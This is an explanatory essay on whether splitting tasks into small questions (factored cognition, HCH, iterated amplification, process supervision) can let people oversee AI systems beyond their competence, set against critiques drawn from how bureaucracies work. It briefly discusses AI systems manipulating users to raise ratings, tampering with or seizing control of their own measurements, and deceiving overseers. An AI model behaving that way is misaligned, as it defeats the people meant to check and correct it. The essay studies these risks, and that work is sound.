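# Bureaucratic Division of Labor and the Limits of Task Decomposition for AI Oversight

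## Overseeing work by splitting it into small tasks

Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and then combining their results. Factories, armies and government offices have long divided both physical labor and thinking this way. Over the past decade, AI safety researchers have proposed using the same method to oversee AI systems, which means judging and correcting their work even when the overseer could not have done it. They hope that a person who cannot check a hard piece of work as a whole can, with help, check it in pieces. How reasonable that hope is depends in part on how well people have divided hard thinking among themselves. Large organizations have the longest record of trying, and researchers have drawn opposite lessons from it.

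Overseeing an AI system is easy when a computer or a person can check its work. A computer can tell who won a game of Go, and a person can tell whether a photograph labeled "cat" shows a cat. Neither check works for setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe such tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do them or understand enough of the situation to judge how well an AI system did them. An overseer could wait to see whether the economy grew, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. User ratings arrive faster, but a system that maximizes them may learn to manipulate users.

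Paul Christiano, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, gave an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that the overseer cannot follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse. An overseer who always refuses permanently gives up much of what the system could do. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, a nonprofit that ran experiments on task decomposition, described the same problem for anyone who relies on experts. Results may take ten years to appear and still be hard to interpret. Checking the expert's reasoning instead is also difficult, because people go to experts who know more than they do.

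### Splitting a question

In its early work with language models, Ought used the example of estimating how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog less than a centimeter long. Hardly anyone knows the answer, but one person could look up or estimate the frog's volume, another could do the same for one of its cells, and dividing the first volume by the second would give an answer. If the frog's volume were 50 cubic millimeters and the cell's were 5,000 cubic micrometers (both numbers are invented), the frog would have about ten million cells, since a cubic millimeter is a billion cubic micrometers.

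Splitting the task is appealing because neither worker needs to know that the other exists, or that anyone is counting cells. But whoever split it did more of the work than it seems. They had to recognize that estimating volumes would be enough, keep the units consistent, and decide that it was acceptable to treat a frog as solid cells when part of it is fluid and bone mineral. A worker estimating the volume of a frog has no reason to raise that last point.

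Factored cognition is the attempt to solve complex thinking tasks in general by splitting them into small, mostly self-contained subtasks for workers who see little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question. The person is then given up to 100 assistants, each a copy of that person with the same ability, motivation and 15-minute limit, but so fast that their answers come back immediately. With this help, the person can answer many more questions. Each assistant is then given 100 assistants, and so on.

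HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for this arrangement with no limit on its depth. It is an imagined tree of people, each with little time, who pass subquestions to further copies of the same arrangement. In this deliberately recursive definition, a person answers a question with the help of a machine, which gives whatever answer that person would give with its help. Christiano offered HCH as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgment. Nobody can build the infinite tree, but people can build small trees, and a model can learn to imitate larger ones.

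### One question on its way down and back

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person at the top cannot study either design in full, so they ask which is more useful, which costs less overall, and what risks or problems each one has. The worker given the usefulness question splits it into questions about which needs each design serves well or badly, how many passengers each could carry and would attract, and how each performs in general, including speeds, waiting times and delays. The worker on passenger numbers asks, among other things, for an estimate of current transit use, corrected for measurement error. That question could be split again until someone at the bottom gets a question as simple as "How many passengers did the turnstiles on this line count last year?"

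The answers then go back up. The bottom worker reports a turnstile count. The worker above corrects it and extends the trend into a forecast. The next worker compares that forecast with the capacity of the main routes and reports which design would carry more people. The worker assessing usefulness weighs this report against the ones on needs and performance. At the top, one person reads three short answers and chooses a design without ever seeing the turnstile count. That person needs more than facts, because they must also decide how much money a shorter wait is worth and how much risk the city should accept.

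If every worker above the bottom level asks three subquestions, a tree with four levels below the top has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 workers. At 15 minutes each, they do a little over 30 hours of work in total. Each answer from the bottom passes through three people before it reaches the top. In general, a tree with *b* subquestions per worker and *d* levels below the top has 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* workers, and this number grows very fast. With 100 subquestions per worker instead of three, two levels take 10,101 workers and four take more than 100 million.

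Hiring 100 million people to compare two transit plans is impractical. Iterated amplification is a training scheme for getting the benefit of a large tree without running it. A model repeatedly learns to imitate a person who has copies of the current model as helpers. At first the model answers at random, so the person ignores it and answers a few easy questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then split a slightly harder question into easy ones, give these to copies of the model and combine their answers. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from this better model. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree that the model replaces, while the person makes only one split at a time.

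*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an outline of the scheme, describes each round as two steps. In amplification, the person works with many copies of the model. Distillation then trains a faster model on what they produce. In its example of a personal assistant, one copy finds a time for the client's recurring team meetings, another picks the client's lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and the person combines the results.

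The finished model does not keep the tree and may reach its answers by quite different steps. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole. Without the tree, an overseer of the finished model relies both on the tree having given good answers and on the model having copied them faithfully. A later tutorial page from Ought, also titled *Factored Cognition*, describes another use of decomposition, in which the steps stay visible and people supervise them directly.

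### Subtasks that stand alone

A subtask is self-contained when the question and any material that comes with it contain everything the worker needs. In Ought's talk *Factored Cognition* (2018), Stuhlmüller described one way to enforce this. Every question gets its own workspace, where a worker can write notes, ask subquestions and reply. A different person answers each subquestion. Only questions and replies pass between workspaces. A question may contain pointers, which are references that a worker can open, so someone can ask why the hero of a novel crashed the car without pasting in the novel.

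Besides saving labor, the short time limit keeps anyone from building up a private understanding that is missing from the written record, which a model will later learn from. In its early trials with people, Ought generally allowed 90 seconds per workspace. It then came to favor limits on text, such as 400 characters, because the rush seemed to make the problems unnecessarily hard.

In an ordinary team, colleagues who plan a transit line together know what the line is for. An analyst who finds that half the turnstiles were broken in March can tell the person making the forecast. If she hears in a meeting that the eastern route has moved, she can mention that the ground there floods. In the tree, the worker who counts passengers does not know that anybody is comparing designs. She can note the broken turnstiles in her answer, if she thinks of it and has room, but her part in the work ends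 there. Nobody will tell her about the eastern route, so what she knows about the flooding helps only if someone happens to ask.

### Producing answers and checking them

People can use subtasks to produce an answer, which is called factored generation, or to judge someone else's answer, which is called factored evaluation. Ought illustrates the difference with a grammar exercise. In factored generation, participants get a sentence and list its nouns. In factored evaluation, they get two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and choose the better one.

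In March 2019 Ought moved its experiments from generating answers to evaluating them. If an expert or a model can already give good answers, the overseer doesn't gain much by rebuilding that ability out of small steps and only needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Ought also expected that checking an answer would often be easier than producing one, as it is with a Sudoku puzzle. But a transit plan lacks the short, simple rules that let a person check each row of a Sudoku separately.

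Stuhlmüller's demonstration comes closer to open-ended work. It concerns Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. A judge who has not read the article about the project must decide whether the plan could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it, or whether it had fundamental flaws. Both answers sound plausible, so the judge asks for arguments. One is that the television show *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete. That argument is weak if the builders doubted that pykrete would work at scale, so the next question is whether they did. The judge then reads two competing quotations from the article. In one, the builders conclude that pykrete is bulletproof, and in the other, they have built a small boat but doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. A person who knows nothing about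 the subject can see which quotation is relevant, and that judgment helps settle how strong the argument is and, in turn, whether the plan could have worked.

### The likeness to a bureaucracy

A bureaucracy is an organization that divides its work into set jobs, arranges them in ranks, and passes instructions down and reports up. The sociologist Max Weber held that bureaucracy emerged to make enterprises stable and predictable, and the consulting firm BCG judges that most large companies still fit his definition.

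The tree of questions has nearly the same shape as a bureaucracy. Subquestions go down like instructions, answers come up like reports, and the person at the top is much like a minister with a one-page brief. Christiano and colleagues liken coordinating copies of a model to organizing a team of people, and they find it encouraging that organizations often do far better than individuals. But officials stay for years, learn how the place works, talk to each other informally and want promotions. A worker in the tree has 15 minutes and no career, which removes some causes of bad administration but also some of the things an office needs to work at all.

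Researchers who favor decomposition think that people or models can answer or check most hard questions by working on small pieces, given enough pieces and good ways to split the questions. Critics think that companies and governments have tried this for generations, with a great deal of money at stake, and have rarely found a good way to split a hard problem. Others agree that bureaucracies often work badly but consider them a poor guide to AI, because copies of one AI system could share a goal, cost little and follow procedures too elaborate for any human staff.

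Much of the disagreement is about why knowledge is lost between the bottom of an organization and the top, a problem organization theorists call control loss. If the cause is conflicting interests, as when officials shade their reports to protect a budget, then AI copies with a single goal might avoid it. If the cause is that a short report cannot hold everything its writer knows, the copies would have the same problem. The sides also disagree about whether hard tasks are what Herbert Simon called "nearly decomposable", meaning that they can be split into parts that need to share little information. A task that is hard to divide among the people doing it might still be divisible among the people checking it, which would be enough for some kinds of oversight. It is also unclear how many human limits AI copies escape. They draw no salary and need not compete for promotion, but a copy that sees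 only its own subquestion knows no more about the rest of the work than a clerk would.

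## The case that hard questions can be answered in small pieces

People can do a 15-minute task many times a week and have a colleague check each result the same day, while the planners of a new transit system see one result after ten years. Anyone training a model can therefore collect thousands of good examples of people answering small questions, but hardly any of people making large decisions well. Christiano, Stuhlmüller and Ought hoped the small examples would be enough, because a large decision might consist of many small questions plus a way to combine the answers.

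Christiano proposes iterated amplification as a way to get from the small questions to the large ones. Each round should let the model answer somewhat harder questions, while the person never handles more than one question and the few answers relevant to it.

The key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. The improvement can be small, since ten copies that together do only 10 percent better than one still give the model something better to imitate. The copies can also work one after another, so splitting a problem can be worthwhile even when extra staff would not speed it up.

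Small gains add up only if each new model copies its team well. Suppose ability were a single number and the helpers raised it by 10 percent every round. With perfect copying, 25 rounds would multiply it almost elevenfold. If each new model lost 5 percent of the ability of the team it imitated, the same 25 rounds would only triple it, and at a loss of just over 9 percent it would not grow at all. The helpers would also have to keep adding to ability in every round, and it is less obvious that they would.

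In 2016 Christiano proposed a way to state what could stop them. The amplified version of a model *A*, written *A*⁺, is what a person can do with copies of *A* within a fixed time limit. A model *C* is reachable from *A* if a chain of one or more steps leads from *A* to *C* and each model in it is no better than the amplified version of the one before. An obstruction is a division of all possible models into a weak group and a strong group, such that amplifying a weak model never gives anything as good as a strong one, so training that starts in the weak group stays there however many rounds it runs.

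His example is a person who is given a string of ones and zeros, one digit per second, and answers yes or no by an inner rule that nobody can discover except by asking. A procedure that lasts 60 seconds cannot find the answer to a 61-digit string. Adding helpers makes no difference, since none of them can take in the 61st digit either. Christiano thought this limit would do real harm only if the rule contained something useful, such as how to make accurate predictions.

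### Testing the training loop on puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five kinds of puzzle with known answers. In one, the model sees a rule σ that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to say where an item *x* ends up after *k* steps. The puzzle splits neatly:

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))

An odd number of steps requires one extra lookup. To go 13 steps, the coordinator asks the model for the item six steps on, asks again for the item six steps on from there, and looks up the last step. A model that can go six steps therefore helps produce training answers for 13 steps, and a model that can go 13 helps produce them for 27.

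The models learned all five kinds of puzzle almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Instead of the tens of millions of correct answers used in ordinary training, the new scheme needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, because splitting a question is much simpler to learn than solving it.

In these experiments, a short program, rather than a person, split the questions. The results were good evidence that a model can learn from a team of its own earlier copies without training becoming unstable. Christiano and colleagues said the results did not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

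### Splitting the cost of a transit system

For real tasks, they offered a worked-out plan for comparing two transit designs. Its branch on cost illustrates what the person in the middle has to do. The worker who gets the question "Compare the total cost of the two designs" asks four questions of their own, about construction, maintenance, non-monetary costs, and how to weigh present costs against future ones. Suppose one design is a tram line and the other a busway, with invented figures throughout.

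The worker estimating construction costs asks what similar projects cost and how this one differs. One helper reports that similar tram lines cost about $1.6 billion, and another reports that this line needs a tunnel, which adds $400 million. The worker reports $2 billion for the tram, then asks the same two questions about the busway and reports $1.2 billion. The worker estimating maintenance costs asks for a list of the kinds of upkeep, gets a separate estimate for each, compares the total with similar systems, and reports $40 million a year for the tram and $90 million for the busway.

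The worker on timing asks what interest the city would pay on its debt, what the money could earn elsewhere, and how much the city cares about later costs for their own sake. If the reply is to discount future costs by 3 percent a year, the tram costs about $2.78 billion over 30 years and the busway $2.96 billion. At 6 percent, the tram costs $2.55 billion and the busway $2.44 billion. Which design is cheaper therefore depends on a discount rate chosen by someone who may never have heard of the tram. The person comparing costs can notice this, because questions go out one at a time and each can depend on earlier answers. A sensible next question would be how certain the tunnel's price is.

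Other helpers report how much land each design takes up, how long construction would disrupt the city, and what the social consequences would be. The person can't work out by arithmetic how many dollars three years of closed streets are worth. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn to make such value judgments from the same examples it learns to estimate costs from.

City planners could compare costs in this way, so the plan is believable. But it uses discounting, a method economists worked out long ago for comparing a cost today with a cost in 30 years. Someone who had never heard of it would add up the raw figures and might never ask how much weight to give future costs, which is the question that decides the matter.

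### Matching long thought, and staying honest

The factored cognition hypothesis is that enough small steps can match the quality of long thought. Stuhlmüller split it into two questions. The first is whether small steps can match what one person could do with plenty of time, on essentially all important tasks. The second is whether, if they can, a large enough tree of these steps would beat every other systematic way of solving problems. Overseeing systems far more capable than people might require the answer to both to be yes.

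Hard questions may be answerable in small pieces because much long thinking looks like a patient search through many options. Someone choosing where to buy a house might consider 200 cities, 30 neighborhoods in each, and 20 features of every neighborhood, such as safety and price, for a total of 120,000 small checks. Copies of the buyer could do all the checks, combine the results for each neighborhood, and compare the neighborhoods in stages to find the best one.

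Stuhlmüller also pointed out that workers who pass each other notes can carry out any computer program, so a tree fails at a problem only when people working in short stretches could not come up with the right program. This is true but offers limited reassurance, because coming up with the program is usually the hard part.

A tree could be capable but deceptive, or honest but too weak to be useful. Christiano considered capability and honesty separately when he introduced HCH. He hoped that practical versions would be as capable as the underlying learning method and would still reflect the person's considered judgment, but he was unsure about both. He also saw a tension between these hopes, because a more guarded person makes the system safer but less capable.

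The argument for honesty is that a person would endorse every step, so harm could arise only through a series of endorsed steps. Stuhlmüller thought this a much better starting point than training on results alone, though "far from a guarantee". A hundred workers who each honestly pick the more appealing of two sentences could together write a very misleading prospectus. A worker who carries out one step of a long calculation may have no idea what it is for. Whether the whole is honest therefore depends partly on how the task is split. Stuhlmüller also expected that getting a model to copy the tree faithfully would require deliberate attempts to make the model fail and tools for inspecting its inner workings.

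### Supervising how the work is done

In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun recommended supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. Outcome supervision adjusts a system according to how well its final results score. Process supervision evaluates each step by whether it is the right thing to do, given its role in the whole. Archaeologists, for example, date the first stone tools by the layer of sediment around them, and date the layer by the traces the earth's magnetic field left in its iron-bearing minerals. Nobody can go back and check the date, so confidence in it has to come from the reasoning.

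Their other example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. This example supports the argument less well, because the engineers understood the parts largely from testing them on the ground, which is a kind of outcome supervision on a smaller scale.

Ought's example was a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person first settles what kind of iron and what benefits they have in mind, then searches for studies. For each study, they ask whether its participants were similar enough to them, whether it was either a randomized trial or an analysis of several, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. They drop the studies that fail and summarize the rest. If none are left, they loosen the question and search again. A supervisor can check any of these steps in minutes, without waiting to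 see how iron affects the person's health.

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that this approach should make AI more useful for work whose results arrive late or never, such as forecasts over decades, policy and research on AI safety. They also argued that it should make cheating harder. A capable system that tries to get a high final score may find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the job, and without a final score there is no such measurement to tamper with. A model could still learn to make a single step look good to the person judging it, but the hope is that it can hide little in a step that is small and well understood.

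However, a developer can almost always raise a given score by training the whole system on it. For example, a system might answer questions by writing a web search, pulling out relevant passages and summarizing them. A developer could train each part separately on good examples. If the developer instead adjusts the search queries until users rate the final answers more highly, the answers may improve, but it gets harder to say what makes a good query apart from the ratings. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure to train whole systems this way, noting that vision and language research had both started with structured systems and dropped them for end-to-end ones that worked much better.

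As a counterweight, they imagined a system that reviews proposed changes to itself and rejects any that would blur the roles of its parts. They conceded that this would protect only individual systems, and only if the line between clear and unclear roles was fairly sharp.

Christiano described the same trade-off in 2023. An overseer who judges proposed actions before seeing their results may fall behind, because AI systems will learn things about the consequences that the overseer does not know. Judging results instead gives a capable system a reason to seize control of whatever measures them. He thought neither problem was serious yet and expected real systems to mix both kinds of supervision. So far, the pressure to judge systems by outcomes looks at least as strong as Ought feared. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers train AI agents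 "to get as much reward as they can".

### When only the judgment has to divide

Oversight by factored evaluation may not need the full hypothesis, because only the question "How good is this proposed action?" has to be divisible into smaller ones. A transit design might depend on thousands of choices that nobody could reconstruct, yet a few small questions could expose a fatal flaw, such as a depot too small for the trams. A reliable choice between two proposals is also enough to train a model toward better ones, so training doesn't require a full evaluation of each proposal.

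This claim is easier to believe, but Christiano had doubts about how much easier. In 2016 he wrote that evaluating arguments may look easier than solving problems from scratch, but that the gap is "probably only superficial". People who can reliably evaluate arguments can build good ones together by proposing many and keeping the best. By this reasoning, a group that cannot solve a task in pieces may not be able to judge it in pieces either.

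The reasoning leaves out how hard it is to find a good proposal. If only one proposal in a billion is good, a group of overseers who can recognize it may still never find it, and an AI system that produces it saves them the search. So the overseers could judge a proposal in small pieces even if they had no hope of solving the problem that way, as long as small questions can reveal the differences between good and bad proposals. They could neither find nor recognize a proposal whose merit lies in a concept they lack.

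### The hard cases that proponents raised

Christiano and Stuhlmüller openly discussed where the hypothesis might fail. The most obvious problem is size. In a tree of 100 million workers, automating nine steps in ten still leaves ten million steps for people. Training a model to imitate whole branches makes the work manageable only if the model can learn a branch from far fewer examples than the branch has steps. Stuhlmüller left open whether this is possible in his 2018 talk.

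Concepts that take months to learn are harder to deal with. Christiano imagined people who had never studied calculus, each working for one day, trying to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Any one of them might not be able to understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who could still write correct sentences about it. He said only that this "sounds like a hard problem".

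Stuhlmüller's version is an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a reader would normally reach after solving dozens of easier ones. He suggested that workers could write out the meaning of every term and statement explicitly, then reason about what they had written. He recognized that early AI researchers had tried something similar, without success, when they wrote out knowledge as symbols and rules. The main advantage he saw over their approach was that his could use enormous amounts of computation, since a model would only ever imitate the results.

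People also have knowledge they cannot put into words. Someone checking a politician's claim adjusts an overall impression with each piece of evidence and may be unable to explain how. Someone stuck on a puzzle may sleep on it and see the answer in the shower the next day. An English speaker can tell at a glance whether two English sentences contradict each other, but workers who did not know the language would have to build up the meaning from pairs of phrases. Stuhlmüller thought that finding the right way to split that task was substantially harder than doing it. Ought chose these kinds of problems for its planned tests because they seemed especially likely to strain the method.

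The general reply was to use the tree to decide how to split the problem. A worker can first ask "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then ask someone else to carry out the suggested approach. With a larger budget, workers can also ask how best to look for approaches. This helps when a good method exists and someone can describe it. It helps less when people can find the next useful question only by struggling with the last one for a week, because a worker with 15 minutes may be no better at naming the method than at solving the problem.

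### What the proponents did next

Ought applied the idea in Elicit, its research assistant for scientific papers. Elicit splits a question such as "Was this a double-blind study?" into tasks small enough that a model only has to check whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. The model can return the relevant phrases and a confidence level. By August 2022, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month. Ought's staff said at the time that they were unsure whether anyone outside Elicit was still working on factored cognition, though they knew of interested researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and New York University. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

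Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. In 2023 he thought iterated amplification was unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. He thought the same of debate, a related method in which AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge. He still considered decomposition a core part of the default approach at all the leading labs, and he mainly regretted working on it too early, with GPT-3.

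In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. In his statement he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. Patel (2026) summarized his view of the remedies in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from November. Christiano thinks better graders, the models or procedures that score an AI system's work, should help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves.

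## The case that organizations show how rarely hard problems can be split

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who had worked at several startups, thought that anyone with experience of a real company could already predict how task decomposition would turn out. He made this case in an August 2022 post that he called a rant. He warned that the post was one-sided and recorded his raw intuitions, and that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He nicknamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and asked why anybody would expect it to work.

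Wentworth took his evidence from ordinary business, where anyone can see the results of dividing up thinking without running an experiment. People often object to the comparison by saying that officials play politics and the workers in a tree of questions would not. Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats he had met were decent people trying to help. He also saw no sign that intelligence agencies worked better than other offices, even though they exist to inform a decision-maker at the top, much as HCH does. So he looked for causes of failure that would remain if everyone meant well.

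### Finding a place to cut

In the 2020 essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth borrows an example from the design writer Don Norman. Norman's fridge had one control labeled "freezer" and another labeled "refrigerator", but each control changed the temperature of both compartments. The fridge had a single thermostat and a single cooling unit. One control set the thermostat, and the other set how much cold air went to each compartment.

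Suppose two people split the job of running this fridge, with one compartment and one control each. In invented units, the fridge makes 100 units of cold and sends 60 to the freezer and 40 to the fresh food. Its owner wants 70 in the freezer and 40 in the fresh food. The person in charge of the freezer raises its share to 70 percent, which leaves the fresh food with 30. The person in charge of the fresh food turns up the thermostat until that compartment gets 40 again, which raises the total to 133 and the freezer to 93. The first person then cuts the freezer's share to 52.5 percent, which raises the fresh food to 63, and the two never reach both targets. One person who knew how the fridge worked would set the total to 110 and the freezer's share to about 64 percent.

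An interface, in Wentworth's sense, is whatever translates between two structures that don't match, such as two compartments and one thermostat. When people divide a task, the interface is what those working on one part must know about another for the results to fit together. Wentworth thinks good interfaces to complicated systems are rare, and his evidence is how much people pay for them. Tax accountants, contract lawyers, lobbyists and programmers earn their living by translating what a client wants into the terms of a system the client finds baffling. Companies would pay enormous sums for a general method of splitting hard problems cleanly, but nobody seems to be selling one.

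*Coordination as a Scarce Resource* applies the same reasoning to managers, entrepreneurs, investment bankers and property developers, who mostly get other people's work to fit together. They are well paid, and those who coordinate more parties tend to earn more. This is reasonable evidence that their work is valuable and hard to replace, but pay is only a rough measure of how many good ways there are to divide work. One reader of the essay pointed out that coordinators may also earn a lot because the work is risky and unpleasant, or because it depends on contacts and trust that take years to build.

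Some of Wentworth's cases also look too easy to fix. At a car dealership, the marketing staff advertise particular cars and the sales staff don't know which ones, so a customer who calls about an advertised car gets a confused answer. The two groups sit apart and seldom talk, but nobody is hiding anything. By his account, army and marine radios were incompatible during the American invasion of Grenada in the 1980s, so an army officer who needed the marines had to call through Fort Bragg in North Carolina from a pay phone. A weekly list of advertised cars would mostly solve the dealership's problem, and compatible radios would have solved the army's.

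Heath and Staudenmayer's *Coordination Neglect* explains these cases better. Organizations often divide tasks and integrate the pieces badly because people's naive theories of organizing lead them to neglect coordination. If that is the main trouble, good splits may be fairly common, and people may simply be careless about integrating the pieces. Carelessness would be much easier for a designer of question trees to remedy than a shortage of good splits.

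Programmers report something closer to a real shortage of good places to split a problem, at least early on. *How to partition teams to move fast?*, a debate about dividing up teams, quotes a programmer who writes as a caveman named Grug. Early in a project, Grug finds everything "very abstract and like water" and tries not to divide it at all. Good cut points, with few connections to the rest of the system, appear later, once the code has taken shape. This is a problem for a tree of questions, because the person at the top has to split the question before anyone has worked on it. They could split it badly, learn from the answers and split it again, but someone with only 15 minutes to work would have to keep track of what the first attempt taught them.

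### Telling expertise from its imitation

Every worker above the bottom of the tree has to decide which answers to trust. Wentworth argues that a person who cannot tell a real expert from an impressive fake probably cannot identify someone else who can. Suppose two geologists disagree about whether a tram tunnel will flood, and the person comparing transit designs asks a helper which one to believe. The helper is a copy of that person, so it knows no more geology. Hiring an adviser to pick the geologist doesn't solve the problem, because the person would still have to decide which adviser to trust.

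The same difficulty shows up in markets. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* contrasts gasoline with intellectual work. Buyers can specify gasoline by type, quantity, time and place, and it has a large, efficient market. Buyers of intellectual work who aren't experts often can't distinguish a good job from a sloppy one, so they rely on reputations, contracts and guesswork.

The argument is strong if only experts can recognize expertise, but laypeople often can too. The judge in Stuhlmüller's pykrete example knew nothing about ships but could see which of two quotations answered the question. A layperson can also check whether a geologist's last ten tunnels flooded. But a track record requires past results, and a quotation settles an argument only if the argument depends on something a layperson can read. The proposals for decomposition are aimed largely at work where results take years to arrive,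 so overseers would have to rely heavily on checking quotations.

### When the question at the top is wrong

A city might ask which of two transit designs is more useful when it really wants to get night-shift nurses to the hospital. Workers at the lower levels could correctly estimate passenger numbers, waiting times and speeds, and still recommend the design that stops running at midnight. A question written in English is already a stand-in for what the asker wants, and Wentworth argues that nothing at the lower levels can correct the resulting error because only the person at the top knows what they meant.

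Defenders of HCH suggested passing the whole question down to many teams, who would take different approaches and criticize each other's work. Wentworth answered that software companies do roughly this. A manager explains the entire problem in reasonable detail, and the programmers still often build the wrong thing. He once heard a web designer ask an engineer to put an item at the top of a page without moving anything else. The engineer insisted that this would push everything down. They argued for half an hour before it turned out that the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down.

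Those two at least knew they had misunderstood each other. It is worse when neither side notices. Even so, the tree can sometimes correct a bad question. A worker who is asked which design is more useful can reply "Useful to whom?", and a strange recommendation may prompt the person at the top to reconsider the question. Both corrections depend on the one person who knows what they want, as Wentworth's argument implies they must, but the workers below can help that person find the mistake.

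One defender also proposed that the people in the tree spend more than 99 percent of their effort checking the tree's own work. Wentworth objected that someone has to decide to do that and know which checks to run. If the people in the tree are expected to solve every problem by thinking of something, the scheme depends on a long list of things they must think of, and nobody has written the list. The defender agreed that there was such a list, but said the scheme needed human judgment precisely because nobody could write down everything required in advance. Wentworth did not accept this, because watching a scheme run doesn't reveal the questions that the people in it failed to ask. He admitted that the same is true of a person thinking alone. Division makes the problem worse to the extent that it adds translations between the person who wants something and the people doing the work.

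### Persuasive messages travel furthest

A worker deep in a large tree might ignore the assigned question and instead argue that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the worker above finds the argument compelling, they pass the message up a level. Wentworth expects a tree with millions of workers to produce many such messages. Each report has little room, so the messages that reach the top are the ones that people most wanted to pass on, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if every worker is honest, because they pass on what they find convincing.

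Any steady difference in how often workers pass on two kinds of mistake compounds with each level. Suppose workers pass on an ordinary mistake one time in ten and a gripping one nine times in ten. After four levels, 1 in 10,000 ordinary mistakes survives, compared with about 6,600 in 10,000 gripping ones. Even if gripping mistakes were a thousand times rarer to begin with, they would outnumber ordinary ones at the top by more than six to one. These rates are invented, and a real tree might do much better.

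Good intentions might even make a false claim more persuasive. Wentworth noted that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers by reflex, and an answer is more convincing without that evidence.

The argument assumes that readers find some false messages more convincing than true ones and cannot easily check them. When a commenter suggested letting the people in the tree run experiments, Wentworth said that this would make him a lot more optimistic. He also thought that copies of a person who was alert to the danger might avoid it, though he added that most people probably think this of themselves and are wrong. Nobody in the exchange measured how often readers are misled this way. The mechanism is plausible, and its force depends on how well a worker can judge a single message, which researchers can test.

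### The lawyer and the business owner

Wentworth's best-known example is writing a contract. A business owner knows roughly what they want from a deal but little about law, while a lawyer knows contract law but little about the business. Together they have all the knowledge needed to write the contract, but Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better one.

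For example, a bakery owner who is about to supply a chain of cafés might tell her lawyer the price, quantities and delivery times. The lawyer drafts a sound agreement with a penalty for late deliveries. The owner doesn't mention that her second oven breaks down every few months, because that seems to be a matter for the repairman. The lawyer could easily have written a clause that allowed a few missed deliveries a year, but had no reason to ask about ovens. A baker who knew contract law would have thought of the oven as soon as she read the penalty clause.

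This pair can also talk for as long as their resources allow, far longer than workers in a tree can. If they still can't solve the problem, workers limited to short written messages should do worse. Wentworth said he had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could also program did far better than a designer and an engineer together, and among people buying mortgages from well-meaning salespeople.

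He gave no measurements, though, and he judged the pair by an unusually high standard. Lawyers who have seen many supply contracts do ask about equipment failures, because they work from checklists based partly on earlier clients' disasters. A contract can also be worse than the ideal one and still be good. An overseer who only wants to know whether the draft could ruin the bakery has an easier job than one who wants the best possible draft.

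The example was aimed at a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), she asked how people could get the best work from a model that knew more than they did in some area. Her test, known as sandwiching, uses a model that is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. For instance, people who know only English and people who are fluent in English and French might both judge a model's translations. The English speakers try to reproduce the bilingual group's judgments, with any help that can be arranged except from that group. The bilingual group's judgments are then used to check theirs.

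Wentworth treated sandwiching as another attempt at division, this time between the person with the expertise and the person with the need. He thought the outcome was predictable, since lawyers and clients had faced the same problem for centuries without finding a good general solution. A commenter on his post objected that sandwiching is a way of scoring oversight methods and doesn't commit anyone to a particular one. Cotra's text supports the commenter, since splitting the problem among many people is one of four kinds of help she lists. The others are training models to assist the judges, getting models to explain themselves in simpler terms, and training the judges and filtering out their mistakes. The contract example is therefore a reason to expect low scores on some sandwiching tests, but not a reason to avoid running them.

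### Problems that cross the cuts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who worked on engineering projects before moving into AI safety, agreed with Wentworth. On his old teams, he said, ten people could design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understood much of the same material. Byrnes sketched algorithms, read specifications for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what users needed. He was not the best person for most of these jobs, but he did them because a problem with a laser is sometimes best solved by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by noticing that the users never needed what the team thought they did.

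If a manager had assigned the laser to one worker and the algorithm to another, the laser worker would have looked for a better laser. They might have found one and reported success without anyone learning that a few lines of code would have solved the problem for free. Byrnes thought that such a project would fail if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

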